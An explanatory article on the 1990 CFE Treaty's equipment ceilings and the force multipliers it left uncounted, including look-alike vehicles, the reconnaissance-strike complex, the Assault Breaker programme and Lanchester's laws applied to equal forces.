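# Force multipliers left outside conventional arms ceilings in Europe

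## What did the CFE Treaty count, and what did it leave uncounted?

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, limited the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Sixteen belonged to NATO, the Western alliance, and six to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led Eastern alliance. The treaty capped the main weapons of a land war but put almost no limits on the guided missiles, radars, command posts and communications that make those weapons more effective.

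In his *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which asked the Senate to approve the treaty, President George Bush called the Soviet advantage in numbers in Europe "overwhelming" and more than forty years old. Earlier talks on cutting troops in Central Europe had opened in Vienna in 1973 and closed in February 1989 without a treaty, although the two sides had at one point reached a preliminary agreement on 700,000 ground troops each, according to NTI, an American research organisation. The State Department concluded that those talks never produced limits that were both workable and verifiable. The CFE negotiations, which began on 9 March 1989 and finished in twenty months, concentrated on equipment and left soldiers for a later round.

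The preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) makes it a priority to eliminate "the capability for launching surprise attack" and for starting a large-scale offensive. That aim shaped what the treaty counted, which was the equipment an army needs to seize territory quickly: tanks to break through, armoured vehicles to carry the infantry behind them, artillery to open the way, and aircraft and helicopters to strike ahead.

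The treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992. By then the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved, and eight successor states had divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. At the first review conference, in May 1996, the parties reported that they had removed more than 58,000 pieces of equipment and carried out more than 2,500 inspections. In 1999 they signed an adapted version that replaced bloc ceilings with national ones, but the NATO states would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never took effect. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, Russia announced its withdrawal on 10 May 2023, the withdrawal took effect on 7 November, and the United States and its NATO allies suspended their participation from 7 December.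 *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet 2025) gives the verdict of a former French adviser who had tried to revive the treaty.

### The unit of account and the ceilings

The CFE Treaty counted platforms, which are the vehicles, guns, launchers and aircraft that carry or fire weapons, as distinct from the munitions, sensors and networks they use. Platforms in the five capped categories are known as treaty-limited equipment. Much of what the treaty left uncounted was what soldiers call force multipliers, meaning equipment or organisation that raises the fighting effect of a force without adding platforms. A night sight is a force multiplier because a tank crew that can see in the dark can fight for more hours of the day. So is a precision-guided munition, a bomb, shell or missile that corrects its course towards a chosen target. A radar aircraft or a radio network can multiply the effect of many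 platforms at once.

The treaty set the same ceilings for each bloc and barred any one state from holding more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total.

| Category | Ceiling for each bloc | Of which in active units | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
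| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

In practice the one-state rule affected only the Soviet Union. Ground equipment above the active-unit figure had to be kept in fenced storage sites, and a state had to give 42 days' notice before moving any of it, except for small numbers sent out for maintenance. According to the American commentary, these storage rules were meant to lower combat readiness and so reduce the capacity for surprise. Readiness is a matter of organisation, so this is one case where the parties restricted something other than the number of platforms, by limiting where platforms could be kept.

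The tanks, armoured vehicles and guns also came under regional limits, which thinned them out in the centre of Europe and prevented a build-up on the northern and southern flanks. Aircraft and helicopters had no regional limits because they move so easily that such limits would be impractical to verify, according to the State Department's commentary for the Senate on *Article III* and Article IV.

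### Where quality entered the definitions

Article II defines tanks and artillery first by role and then by measurements. A battle tank is an armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and a high level of protection. It must run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and carry a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn through 360 degrees. A vehicle that meets these thresholds counts as one tank, however far it exceeds them. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), an integral part of the treaty that named the models then in service, lists the T-34, a Soviet tank of the Second World War, alongside the American M-1.

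The treaty defines "unladen weight" to exclude ammunition, fuel, spare parts, the crew and removable reactive armour. Reactive armour consists of explosive plates on the outside of a tank that disrupt an incoming anti-tank warhead. Excluding it probably changed the classification of very few vehicles, since most tanks weighed far more than 16.5 tonnes with or without it. But the exclusion is a good guide to how the negotiators thought. They weighed the bare vehicle and ignored what a crew could add or remove, even where it might decide whether the tank survived a hit.

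The treaty made one allowance for quality. Its description of a tank's role takes precedence over the measurements. According to the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, this was in case a state fielded a vehicle that did a tank's work with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more capable. The other parties could then ask the Joint Consultative Group, a standing committee of all the parties, to treat the vehicle as a tank and change the criteria. The group worked by consensus, however, so the state that owned the vehicle could refuse.

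Armoured combat vehicles came in three grades, with tighter limits on the better-armed ones. An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and normally carries a weapon of less than 20 mm. An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also transports a squad but has a cannon of 20 mm or more. A heavy armament combat vehicle weighs at least 6 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 mm, but is not a tank. Of the 30,000 vehicles allowed to each bloc, no more than 18,000 could belong to the two better-armed grades together, and no more than 1,500 could be heavy armament combat vehicles, so a bloc at its full ceiling had to hold at least 12,000 personnel carriers. According to the commentary on Article III and Article IV, the purpose was to reduce the offensive potential of mechanised formations. This is a crude qualitative limit, a restriction on how capable weapons may be, based on calibre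 alone. By definition, an infantry fighting vehicle "sometimes" has an anti-tank missile launcher, but it counts the same with or without one.

The treaty also defined artillery by calibre, counting guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm and above. Accuracy mattered in one case. The Soviet army had a 100 mm anti-tank gun that could also fire indirectly, at targets its crew could not see, but the negotiators left it off the artillery list because it was inaccurate when used that way. No one proposed counting an unusually accurate howitzer as more than one.

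The treaty defined combat aircraft by function, with no threshold of weight or calibre. The definition covered fixed-wing and swing-wing aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets", together with any version of such an aircraft that did other military work, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving an enemy's radars and radios). Some force multipliers therefore counted, if they were built on the airframe of a fighter or bomber. One was the Su-24MR, a reconnaissance version of a Soviet strike aircraft. According to Air Force Magazine (1998), it had lost its attack capability and carried a side-looking radar among other sensors. The Su-24 was on the treaty's list of combat aircraft, and all versions of a listed type counted, so a Su-24MR used up a place that a bomber could have filled. This did not apply to land-based naval aircraft, which a separate political declaration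 had taken out of the treaty's count. In 1998 Russia's air force had 80 Su-24MRs and its navy had 32.

The rules for trainers also covered sensors. States could take certain old two-seat aircraft out of the count by disarming them, an option that the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification* restricted to seven Soviet-designed models. According to the State Department's commentary, in the part that runs from *Article XXII* into the protocols, states had to remove the reconnaissance and electronic-warfare systems, with their antennae and wiring, as well as the weapon mounts and aiming equipment.

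Helicopters are the category in which the treaty's definitions refer directly to guided weapons. An attack helicopter is equipped to fire guided weapons against armour, ground targets or other aircraft, and has an integrated fire control and aiming system for them. A helicopter armed only with guns, unguided rockets or bombs is a combat support helicopter, a type that had no ceiling. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (1990), a state could take a multi-purpose helicopter out of the count by removing the launching devices for guided weapons, disabling any mounts built into the airframe, and stripping out the aiming system and its wiring. It also had to give the other parties a block diagram of the system and photographs of each component's place before and after removal. The deadline was at least 42 days before the state converted the first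 helicopter of a type, or when the treaty entered into force if the state declared both attack and support versions of the same type.

When the parties wanted to limit a munition and its sight, they could do so by limiting the helicopter that carried them. But they limited only the presence of the equipment. The AH-64 Apache, a specialised American attack helicopter, and the Gazelle, a light helicopter that several armies adapted for anti-tank missiles, are both on the treaty's list, and each counts as one regardless of the number of missiles aboard, their range or the quality of the sight.

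The Soviet Union also obtained an exemption from the ceiling for up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters that were equipped for reconnaissance, for spotting (directing artillery fire) or for sampling chemical, biological and radiological contamination. The rule for aircraft was the opposite, so a Su-24 fitted with sensors still counted.

### Bridge-layers and look-alikes

The parties set a separate limit on one type of support equipment, the armoured vehicle-launched bridge. This is an armoured vehicle that carries a folding or sliding bridge, lays it across a stream or ditch, and can pick it up again on the far side. It takes no part in the fighting, but it lets an attacking column keep moving where it would otherwise stop. Article XI allowed each bloc 740 of them in active units.

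This ceiling was looser than the other five. A bloc could own any number of bridge-layers if it kept the surplus over 740 in storage, with no more than 50 of the surplus out at a time, not counting those under maintenance. According to the commentary on *Article IX* and the articles after it, individual states had no declared maximum for bridge-layers, so none could formally be held responsible if its bloc went over 740. Even so, Article XI is evidence that the negotiators understood force multipliers and could write a limit for one. The bridge-layer was an easy choice because it is a large vehicle that inspectors can count in person, and its use in a surprise attack is obvious.

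The treaty left far more support equipment uncounted through a category called "look-alikes". Armies build command posts, signals vehicles and missile carriers on the hulls of ordinary personnel carriers, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Article II exempts such a vehicle from the ceiling if it has no gun of 20 mm or more and its interior is built so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. The protocol on existing types lists the versions that qualify. For the M113, an American personnel carrier used across NATO, they include command posts, signals vehicles, artillery observation and fire-control vehicles, and carriers for the TOW and MILAN anti-tank missiles. For the German Fuchs, they include versions for electronic warfare and for the RASIT ground-surveillance radar. The Eastern list has dozens of command, radio and artillery-control vehicles on BTR and MT-LB hulls.

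The counting rules are odd if one thinks about fighting power. The treaty counts an M113 that carries a squad of riflemen, but not one whose seats have been replaced with a TOW launcher that can destroy a tank at long range, or with the radios that direct a battery of guns.

The parties applied this test very literally to the MT-LB, a tracked Soviet vehicle that some armies used to carry infantry and the Soviet army mostly used to tow anti-tank guns. Moscow wanted to exclude it altogether. Under the compromise, an MT-LB stopped counting once its owner had removed the left-hand seats and welded ammunition racks to the wall and floor in at least six places. The Soviet Union held 10,200 MT-LBs when the treaty was signed but reported only 1,300 as unmodified, so only those 1,300 counted.

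States had to report look-alikes and open them to inspection, but this transparency measure set no ceiling. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes a similar duty to report the command organisation of land and air forces down to the level of the brigade, regiment or wing. These reports showed which brigade answered to which division, but not how quickly an order or a target's position could pass between them, and no provision limited that speed.

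### Sorting the equipment of a corps

A corps is an army formation made up of several divisions. An inspector going through the equipment of an American corps in Germany in 1990 would find most of the types listed by name in the protocol.

| Equipment | Under a ceiling? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M-1 tank | Yes | Named as a battle tank |
| The tank's ammunition, night sight and fire-control computer | No | No category covers them |
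| M2 Bradley | Yes, and under the sub-limit for better-armed vehicles | Named as an infantry fighting vehicle |
| The Bradley's anti-tank missiles | No | Only the vehicle counts |
| M113 with an infantry squad | Yes | Named as a personnel carrier |
| M113 as command post or TOW carrier | No, though its owner must report it | Look-alike |
| M109 howitzer | Yes | Calibre of 155 mm |
| Its shells, guided or unguided | No | Only the gun counts |
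| 107 mm mortar on an M106 vehicle | The mortar does, the vehicle does not | Artillery from 100 mm; the vehicle is a look-alike |
| 81 mm mortar | No | Below 100 mm |
| MLRS rocket launcher | Yes | Calibre of 227 mm |
| Its rockets | No | Only the launcher counts |
| AH-64 Apache | Yes | Specialised attack helicopter |
| The Apache's missiles | No | They define the category but have no count of their own |
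| OH-58 Kiowa | Only if fitted for guided weapons | On both the attack and the support lists |
| Black Hawk | No | Combat support helicopter |
| M60 bridge-layer | Yes, under the separate limit of 740 | Article XI |
| Portable missiles, ground radars, radios | No | No category covers them |

The count for every platform in the table is the same whether the corps has ammunition for two days or two months. A launcher counts as one piece of artillery whether it has one load of unguided rockets or fifty loads of guided ones.

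Some of the equipment that a corps commander would rely on belongs to other formations or services. When that equipment is an unarmed support aircraft, whether the treaty counts it depends on the origin of its airframe, regardless of the work it does. NATO's E-3, a radar aircraft built on a Boeing airliner's airframe, is unarmed and is not a version of any armed aircraft, so it fails both halves of the definition of combat aircraft. A tanker built on an airliner's airframe fails for the same reason, although it may let a fighter stay up for twice as long. A Tu-16 fitted with the same tanking equipment would count, because that Soviet bomber is on the treaty's list and the definition covers all versions.

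Air defence missiles fall outside the treaty's ceilings because Article II defines artillery as systems that engage ground targets. An armoured vehicle carrying them is also excluded if it qualifies as a look-alike, as the British Spartan with Javelin anti-aircraft missiles did. Launchers for a single large ballistic missile, such as the Soviet Scud, are excluded because they are not guns, howitzers, mortars or multiple rocket launchers, and none appears among the listed types. Anti-tank missiles that two soldiers carry on their backs are not counted because they have no platform.

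The small reconnaissance drones of 1990 were not counted because they carried no weapons and were not derived from armed aircraft. But the treaty's definition of combat aircraft does not mention a pilot. On the wording alone, a fixed-wing drone armed and equipped to engage targets would count as a combat aircraft, just as an F-15 would. A data link, which passes a target's position from a sensor to a weapon as digital messages, is a capability spread over radios, software and procedures in many vehicles. Article II has no term for such a capability.

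The treaty also included a specific right to withdraw that applied only to the five categories. Under Article XIX, a state could leave if another party built up tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft or attack helicopters not covered by the treaty's limits, in numbers that obviously threatened the balance in Europe. A state alarmed by a rival's new missiles or sensors could not use that clause and would have had to rely on the general right to withdraw over "extraordinary events" that jeopardised its supreme interests.

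### Replacing old models with new ones

The parties were free to modernise their equipment within the five categories. A new type that met a category's definition counted from the day it entered service in the treaty's area, so a party could not avoid a ceiling by developing a new tank. But a new tank counted the same as the one it replaced, even if it was more capable.

Article IX made it easy to replace old equipment with better equipment while staying within the ceilings. A state that already held as many tanks as it was allowed could take some old ones out of service and park them at a declared site to await disposal. These dropped out of the count at once, so new tanks could take their places before the old ones were destroyed or left the area. The State Department's commentary on *Article IX* describes its purpose as helping states to modernise, and notes that units could stay at full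 strength throughout. To prevent hidden stockpiles, the article limited the equipment a state could have awaiting disposal at any one time to 250 items or one per cent of its holdings, whichever was greater. This slowed the exchange a little but did not limit how much a state could exchange over the years.

The reductions could raise the average quality of a force, because states could choose which models to destroy. For example, an army with 500 old T-55 tanks and 500 newer T-72s could comply with a new ceiling of 700 by scrapping 300 T-55s. The share of T-72s would rise from half to about 71 per cent. If the army later replaced the remaining 200 T-55s with T-72s, the share would reach 100 per cent and the declared total would still be 700.

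Britain made this kind of exchange in its helicopter fleet. The UK government's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings* (2017) records that the number of Lynx helicopters fell from 63 in 2010 to 34 as part of a programme to replace them with the Wildcat, of which Britain by then declared 16. The declaration also included obsolete aircraft that were no longer operational, which made up about 2 per cent of the 620 listed.

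Upgrades within a single type were even less visible. The American M-60A1 and M-60A3 tanks both counted as "M-60", and the State Department's commentary from *Article XXII* onward calls such models "slightly modified" and externally similar. But the A3 had a laser rangefinder and a ballistic computer, and many had a thermal sight that could show a warm engine through darkness and smoke. A state did have to notify the others when a new version entered service. The technical data it had to provide for a tank were the type, national designation, main gun calibre and unladen weight. For an aircraft or attack helicopter, it had to provide only the type and designation. A new version that looked much the same from outside did not need a photograph.

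## How does a reconnaissance-strike complex work?

The CFE Treaty did not count guided munitions, sensors or radios, which have their greatest effect when an army joins them into one system. Soviet officers called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex. It links sensors, a command network and long-range guided weapons so closely that a commander can strike a target soon after finding it. In the 1980s the targets that mattered most were columns of tanks and trucks still on their way to the front. Armies could already bomb fixed targets, such as bridges and airfields, a hundred kilometres behind the lines, but a column driving at 20 km/h moves 20 kilometres in the hour after it is spotted.

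### From detection to strike

Hitting such a column takes eight steps: detecting it, locating it, identifying it, passing the data to a headquarters, deciding to attack, firing, guiding the weapon to the target, and assessing the result. NATO's armies had or were developing separate equipment for most of these steps.

Aircraft flying on their own side of the front did most of the detection. Moving-target radar picks out moving vehicles because their echoes return at a slightly different frequency from those of the ground around them. Other systems, such as the American Guardrail, intercepted enemy radio traffic.

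A moving-target radar loses a vehicle that stops. To locate a stationary vehicle, an aircraft needs a synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along the flight path into a detailed picture of the ground. The American TR-1, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, carried one. Receivers in several places can also locate a transmitter by comparing exactly when its signal reaches each one. Congress and the Air Force gave up plans to buy a system of this kind for finding air defence radars, the Precision Location Strike System, after Congress had put about $675 million into it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Technology for NATO* (1987), a study for Congress, no other tactical system located transmitters as quickly and accurately, but this one sometimes reported one transmitter as several.

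Identification was harder, because a tank battalion and a convoy of fuel lorries can look much alike on a moving-target radar. The US Army was developing Aquila, a small remotely piloted aircraft that could distinguish individual vehicles, but over a much smaller area than a radar aircraft could search. At longer range, analysts had to compare reports from different sensors. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments Volume II* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) describes BETA, an experimental centre for doing this by computer, which the Pentagon set up in 1977 under DARPA, its advanced research agency. The designers expected several hundred thousand objects of interest on a European battlefield and wanted to reduce them to some thousands of likely targets almost as the reports came in. The existing software they had planned to use proved inadequate, and the extra programming delayed the project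 and left it with fewer functions.

A finished report still had to reach someone with a weapon in range and the authority to use it. Many of these reports went through slow data-handling systems, and a large air strike took many hours to plan, although commanders could redirect it at shorter notice. NATO had guns, rocket launchers with a range of about 30 kilometres, a few types of strike aircraft and the ageing Lance missile. A weapon could reach a fixed point using inertial guidance, which calculates position from measured acceleration. To hit a moving column, it also needed corrections in flight or its own seeker for the last stretch. The crew then had to find out whether the strike had worked. The moving-target radar was poor at showing this because a column disappears from its screen both when it is destroyed and when it parks.

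The speed of a reconnaissance-strike complex depends mostly on its slowest step. Locating enemy units from many kinds of sensor data took several hours, according to *New Technology for NATO*, and the units then had to stay under surveillance until the attack. Cutting a missile's flight time from six minutes to three makes little difference if the headquarters needs three hours to choose a target. Every step must also succeed, so the whole attack can be no more reliable than the least reliable step.

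### The second wave on the road

The Soviet practice of attacking in echelons, or successive waves, provided the targets for the reconnaissance-strike complex. Adamsky (2010) explains in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* that Soviet planners of the 1960s had to disperse their forces, so that one nuclear weapon could not destroy many of them, but also had to mass them to break through a defended front. They decided that the echelons would wait well apart in the rear and close up only at the line of contact, where they would be too near NATO's own troops for NATO to use tactical nuclear weapons.

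The pattern repeated at every level. A front, or group of armies, had a first and a second echelon of armies, and each army arranged its divisions in the same way. A single American or German division might fight two Soviet divisions, then a fresh one from the same army, and then the leading units of the next army, with no time to recover in between. NATO had no comparable depth of reserves.

The later echelons had to travel to the front, and the forces furthest back would cross Eastern Europe by rail, continue by road and cover the last stretch under their own power. *New Technology for NATO* put the assembly areas of divisions 70 to 150 kilometres from the front and those of regiments 30 to 70 kilometres from it. Between these areas, the vehicles would move in columns on the roads, where they would be easier to detect than when halted and hidden.

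AirLand Battle, the doctrine in the US Army's 1982 field manual, combined long-range strikes on the second echelon with ground attacks. General Donn Starry, its main author, expected front-line troops to keep fighting the first echelon while the strikes delayed the second. According to Adamsky, Starry also expected the delay to give American political leaders time to authorise battlefield nuclear weapons.

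NATO's version was Follow-on Forces Attack. The alliance's Defence Planning Committee approved planning guidelines for it on 9 November 1984, according to IAI (1986), an Italian research institute. The concept relied on missiles, artillery and aircraft, because NATO would not publicly adopt a plan to send its armies deep into the East. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had warned that within days of an attack he would have to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons, and he wanted a conventional alternative. The strikes only had to slow the second echelon, not destroy all of it, so that NATO's divisions could deal with one wave before the next arrived. Nearly all the studies that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed favoured targets within 100 to 150 kilometres, where a strike would help the defenders soonest.

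Some European governments objected that the money would be diverted from the battle at the front, which they thought more urgent. Other critics argued that if the Soviet army put more of its strength into the first wave, there would be less behind it to hit. The Soviet army was developing operational manoeuvre groups, armoured formations meant to break into NATO's rear early in a war. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that Soviet commanders could concentrate forces at the front, but thought they would be limited by geography and because massed forces would again invite a nuclear strike. Bringing more units forward before attacking would also give NATO more warning.

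### Assault Breaker

The American attempt to build the whole chain began in 1978. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Congress that year that precision-guided weapons were "our greatest single potential for force multiplication". *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) reports his argument that these weapons would let the United States deter a war without matching the Soviet Union tank for tank. DARPA ran the programme, called Assault Breaker. DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, approved it despite a worry that the system was "fragile" because it linked several devices that no one had tried in combat.

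An airborne radar called Pave Mover was to search the enemy's rear from behind NATO's lines, alternating between detecting moving targets and making images. It would send its data to a ground station, where staff would combine them with other reports and choose a target, such as a column of tanks. A ballistic missile would then take off on inertial guidance, and Pave Mover would track both the missile and the column and send the missile corrections. The missile only had to reach a "basket", a region near the column, and release submunitions, small weapons that would each find a tank on its own. The engineers worked out the size of the basket from the area that a submunition could search, and then worked out how accurate the radar and the missile had to be from the size of the basket.

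DARPA had two companies compete for each main component. General Dynamics built a gliding submunition with an infrared seeker, which scanned a strip of ground 500 to 1,000 metres wide, dived into any object that matched a tank and set off a charge against the thin armour on top. Avco's Skeet fired a metal slug at the tank from about a hundred metres up. Sensor-fuzed weapons such as Skeet cost between a fifth and a tenth as much as gliding ones, but they penetrated less armour and searched about a fiftieth of the area, so they needed a more accurate missile and more recent target data.

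The engineers tested the parts separately before joining them. They tested the seekers on towers and on helicopters flown over tanks, and the dispensers in wind tunnels and on high-speed tracks. DARPA dropped a rival seeker using millimetre-wave radar, which works better than infrared through cloud and smoke, after it failed its free-fall tests. Both radars located and tracked targets, but their software was much larger than planned, which delayed the programme by about a year. Both missiles, one derived from Patriot and the other from Lance, reached the required accuracy.

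The last trials took place at White Sands, New Mexico, in late 1982. Several failed, but in the final one, five of the General Dynamics submunitions hit five tanks, one each. Skeet hit nothing in this series. The 1991 history by Van Atta and colleagues calls the result a clear demonstration that the technology could be made to work. That seems fair for the submunition, but the result is much weaker evidence for the chain as a whole. The plan had included shots at moving tanks, but the tanks were standing still, so the trials did not test whether the data link and decisions were fast enough to hit a moving target. A radar on the ground took the place of Pave Mover, and DARPA ran out of time to connect BETA to the system as planned.

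The engineering was also unfinished. General Donald Keith, who headed the Army's research, had told Congress that the infrared sensor was not yet small enough to fit beside the explosive charge in a missile's warhead.

The Army and the Air Force did not adopt Assault Breaker as a single system. Van Atta and colleagues (2003) give several reasons. The Army would have had to depend on an Air Force radar for its targets, and the Air Force would have had to find targets for the Army instead of attacking them itself. Long-range missiles also competed for money with the M1 tanks and F-16 fighters that the services were then buying. Each service already had projects under its own control that promised some of the same benefits.

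The parts therefore became separate programs. Pave Mover became JSTARS, a radar carried on a converted Boeing 707 known as the E-8, which the Air Force flew and the Army helped to crew. According to DARPA's *JSTARS*, the radar's developers had added modes that could detect helicopters and even rotating antennas. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ESD Tunes Up For a Tactical Push* reported that each of its signal processors performed 625 million operations a second, about as many as a Cray-1 supercomputer. However, the developers put off missile guidance, and in 2003 JSTARS still could not guide missiles in flight.

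The missile derived from Lance became the Army Tactical Missile System, or ATACMS, which first flew in April 1988 and had a range of well over 100 kilometres. Its first warhead scattered bomblets that were effective against missile sites and supply depots but not against tanks. A version with 13 tank-seeking submunitions reached limited production, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2003, more than twenty years after the trials at White Sands.

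Neither ATACMS nor the E-8 added to the totals limited by the CFE ceilings. The Army fired ATACMS from the rocket launchers it already had, and the E-8, like the E-3, was not counted.

Assault Breaker itself was cheap by military standards. DARPA spent about $155 million on it and the studies behind it, and about $50 million more on the radar. By 1991 the expected cost of ATACMS and JSTARS together was close to $10 billion. An Air Force programme for a stealthy cruise missile meant to do some of the same work ended in 1994, after the price of each missile had risen from an estimated $728,000 to more than $2 million.

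### Doubts in 1987

When the Office of Technology Assessment examined these systems for Congress, most already existed or were well advanced in development. It was more worried about how they would perform together against an enemy trying to defeat them than about whether each could be made to work.

Much of the argument was about the E-8, a large, slow aircraft that constantly emits radar signals. Critics said it would have to stay so far back to survive that it would be almost useless. According to the study, the aircraft would fly further from the front than its planners had intended, and hills and trees would hide more of the ground, but its value would fall only gradually with distance. A jammer built specifically against its radar could severely handicap it in some cases, but no one had yet established how likely or practical such a jammer was.

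Weather affected several steps at once. Of NATO's strike aircraft, only the F-111 and the Tornado could attack effectively at night or in bad weather, and cloud or smoke could blind an infrared seeker. Seekers could also be deceived, most simply by a decoy that gave off heat like a tank's engine. The study listed countermeasures against seekers and warheads among its major uncertainties, and *New Technology for NATO* suggested that rigorous testing might have to continue throughout such weapons' development.

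Cost was a problem because a partial system might be worth very little. The Air Force expected to spend about $3 billion on ten E-8s, which would be of limited use against tanks until the launchers and aircraft they served had suitable munitions. The Dutch and the Belgians thought their armed forces were too small to support a complete system. Aircraft partly avoided the problem, because a pilot who finds the road empty can look further along it. A ballistic missile depends entirely on the data it receives, so with missiles every part of the system has to work.

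### The Soviet version

Soviet theorists began writing about such systems before the Soviet Union had any. According to Adamsky, they reasoned that as targets became more mobile and better at deception, the time between finding one and losing it would shrink. Their remedy was to combine reconnaissance, command and precise fire permanently in one organisation, instead of assembling them for each attack.

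Reconnaissance-fire and reconnaissance-strike complexes differed mainly in reach. A reconnaissance-fire complex joined sensors to guns and rocket launchers and served commanders at the front, against targets within artillery range, some tens of kilometres away. A reconnaissance-strike complex used missiles and aircraft and served higher headquarters, against targets up to several hundred kilometres away. Both followed the same sequence of steps, but the longer flight and the greater distance from the sensor made the strike complex harder to build.

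The term for the shorter-range complex appeared in print, somewhat obscurely, in 1979, and Warsaw Pact officers were familiar with it by 1982. Soviet journals attributed the whole idea to the Americans, and the Soviet military dictionary listed it as a foreign term. American specialists regarded it as a Soviet invention with no Western equivalent. Both views are partly true. The United States had built most of the components but treated them as a way to deal with the second echelon in Germany, while the Soviet General Staff saw a change in the nature of war. In Adamsky's account, Soviet analysts who studied the Assault Breaker tests gave the Americans more credit than they had earned. *The Soviet Union* (Pilat and Garrity, 1990) describes a Los Alamos workshop in July 1989 where specialists still saw alarm among Soviet analysts at Western conventional weapons.

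In the Zapad-83 exercise, Soviet troops practised commanding their own complexes and attacking the enemy's. But Soviet equipment never met the requirements of the theory. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who had championed these ideas as chief of the General Staff, lost that post in September 1984. He wrote in the mid-1980s that the new weapons did not yet exist in sufficient quantity. In Afghanistan, the Soviet army connected reconnaissance, command and fire in only a few local operations.

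### A worked example

Suppose that 100 companies of vehicles are driving towards the front, and that NATO has launchers with one missile ready for each company. The figures here are invented. The chance of success is 0.9 for detecting a company, 0.9 for locating it, 0.8 for identifying it correctly, 0.9 for passing the data, 0.9 for a decision to attack, 0.9 for a successful launch and flight, and 0.6 for the submunitions to find and hit vehicles in the area they search. Each figure assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. Assessment comes after the strike, so it does not affect the first shot. The chance that everything works is

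0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.28.

Most of the steps succeed nine times out of ten, but the missiles hit only about 28 companies in 100, even when every company is at its predicted location.

The companies stay on a known road. NATO assumes they move at 20 km/h, but their true speed is equally likely to be anything from 15 to 25 km/h. After an hour's delay, a company may be anywhere on a 10-kilometre stretch of the road. The submunitions from one missile can search 2 kilometres of it, so the chance that they come down in the right place is 2 in 10.

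| Delay from detection to strike | Stretch where the company may be | Chance that it is in the searched area | Companies hit out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 km | 20% | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 5 km | 40% | 11 |
| 15 minutes | 2.5 km | 80% | 23 |
| 12 minutes | 2 km | 100% | 28 |

Cutting the delay from 60 minutes to 15 raises the number of companies hit from 6 to 23, with the same launchers and missiles. To get that result without cutting the delay, NATO would have to fire four missiles at each company, aimed at neighbouring stretches of road. In this example, cutting the delay below 12 minutes brings no further gain, and only better sensors, links or submunitions would help.

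The gain is also easy to lose. If jamming cuts the chance of passing the data from 0.9 to 0.3, the number of companies falls from 23 to fewer than 8. Bad weather may degrade the sensors and the seekers on the same day, so actual results would probably vary more than these averages suggest.

Correcting the missile in flight, as Pave Mover was meant to do, reduces the uncertainty about the target's position. With an update three minutes before arrival, the company can be anywhere on a stretch of only half a kilometre, however long the headquarters took to decide, provided that the radar has tracked it throughout. JSTARS entered service without in-flight correction, so a missile fired on its data still depended on how quickly the people on the ground could act.

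## How much can uncounted equipment change the balance between equal forces?

Suppose each bloc holds the 20,000 tanks the CFE Treaty allowed it, but better sights, ammunition and target reports make one side's tanks twice as effective as the other's. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published simple equations for battles of this kind. Their results depend on how the two sides find and shoot at each other.

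### Lanchester's laws

The square law describes aimed fire, in which every tank can see and reach every enemy tank, destroys targets at a steady rate, and switches to a new target immediately after each kill. If A and B are the numbers of tanks on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one tank on each side destroys enemy tanks per hour, then side A loses bB tanks an hour and side B loses aA. The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength is the kill rate of one of its tanks multiplied by the square of its number of tanks.

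If a is twice b and both sides start with 20,000 tanks, the constant is 2 × 20,000² − 20,000², or 20,000², in units of b. When side B has no tanks left, 2A² equals 20,000², so side A still has about 14,140. Side B would need to start with √2 × 20,000 tanks, or about 28,280, to fight to a draw.

The linear law fits two other situations. In one, the battle is a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where extra tanks must wait behind the first. In the other, both sides fire blindly into an area, so a side with fewer tanks left also presents fewer targets. In both cases the constant is aA − bB, so a side's strength is proportional to its number of tanks rather than to the square of that number.

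| | Better side has left | Other side needs for a draw | One better tank is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | about 14,140 | about 28,280 | 1.41 ordinary tanks |
| Linear law | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 ordinary tanks |

The square law is a fairly good argument for counting platforms, because under it an army that doubles its tanks can match an enemy whose tanks are four times as effective. But even under it, the doubled effectiveness in this example has the same effect as adding about 8,280 tanks, or 41 per cent of the ceiling.

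Sensors can also change which law applies. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman combined the two laws to model an ambush, in which one side aims and the other fires blindly. The blind side's fire becomes less effective as its targets thin out, while the aimed fire does not. If each side again has 20,000 tanks, all equally destructive at the start, the side that can see wins with 10,000 left. The blind side would have needed about 28,280 tanks for a draw. Both sides have identical guns and armour, so the whole difference comes from the sensors, which the treaty did not count.

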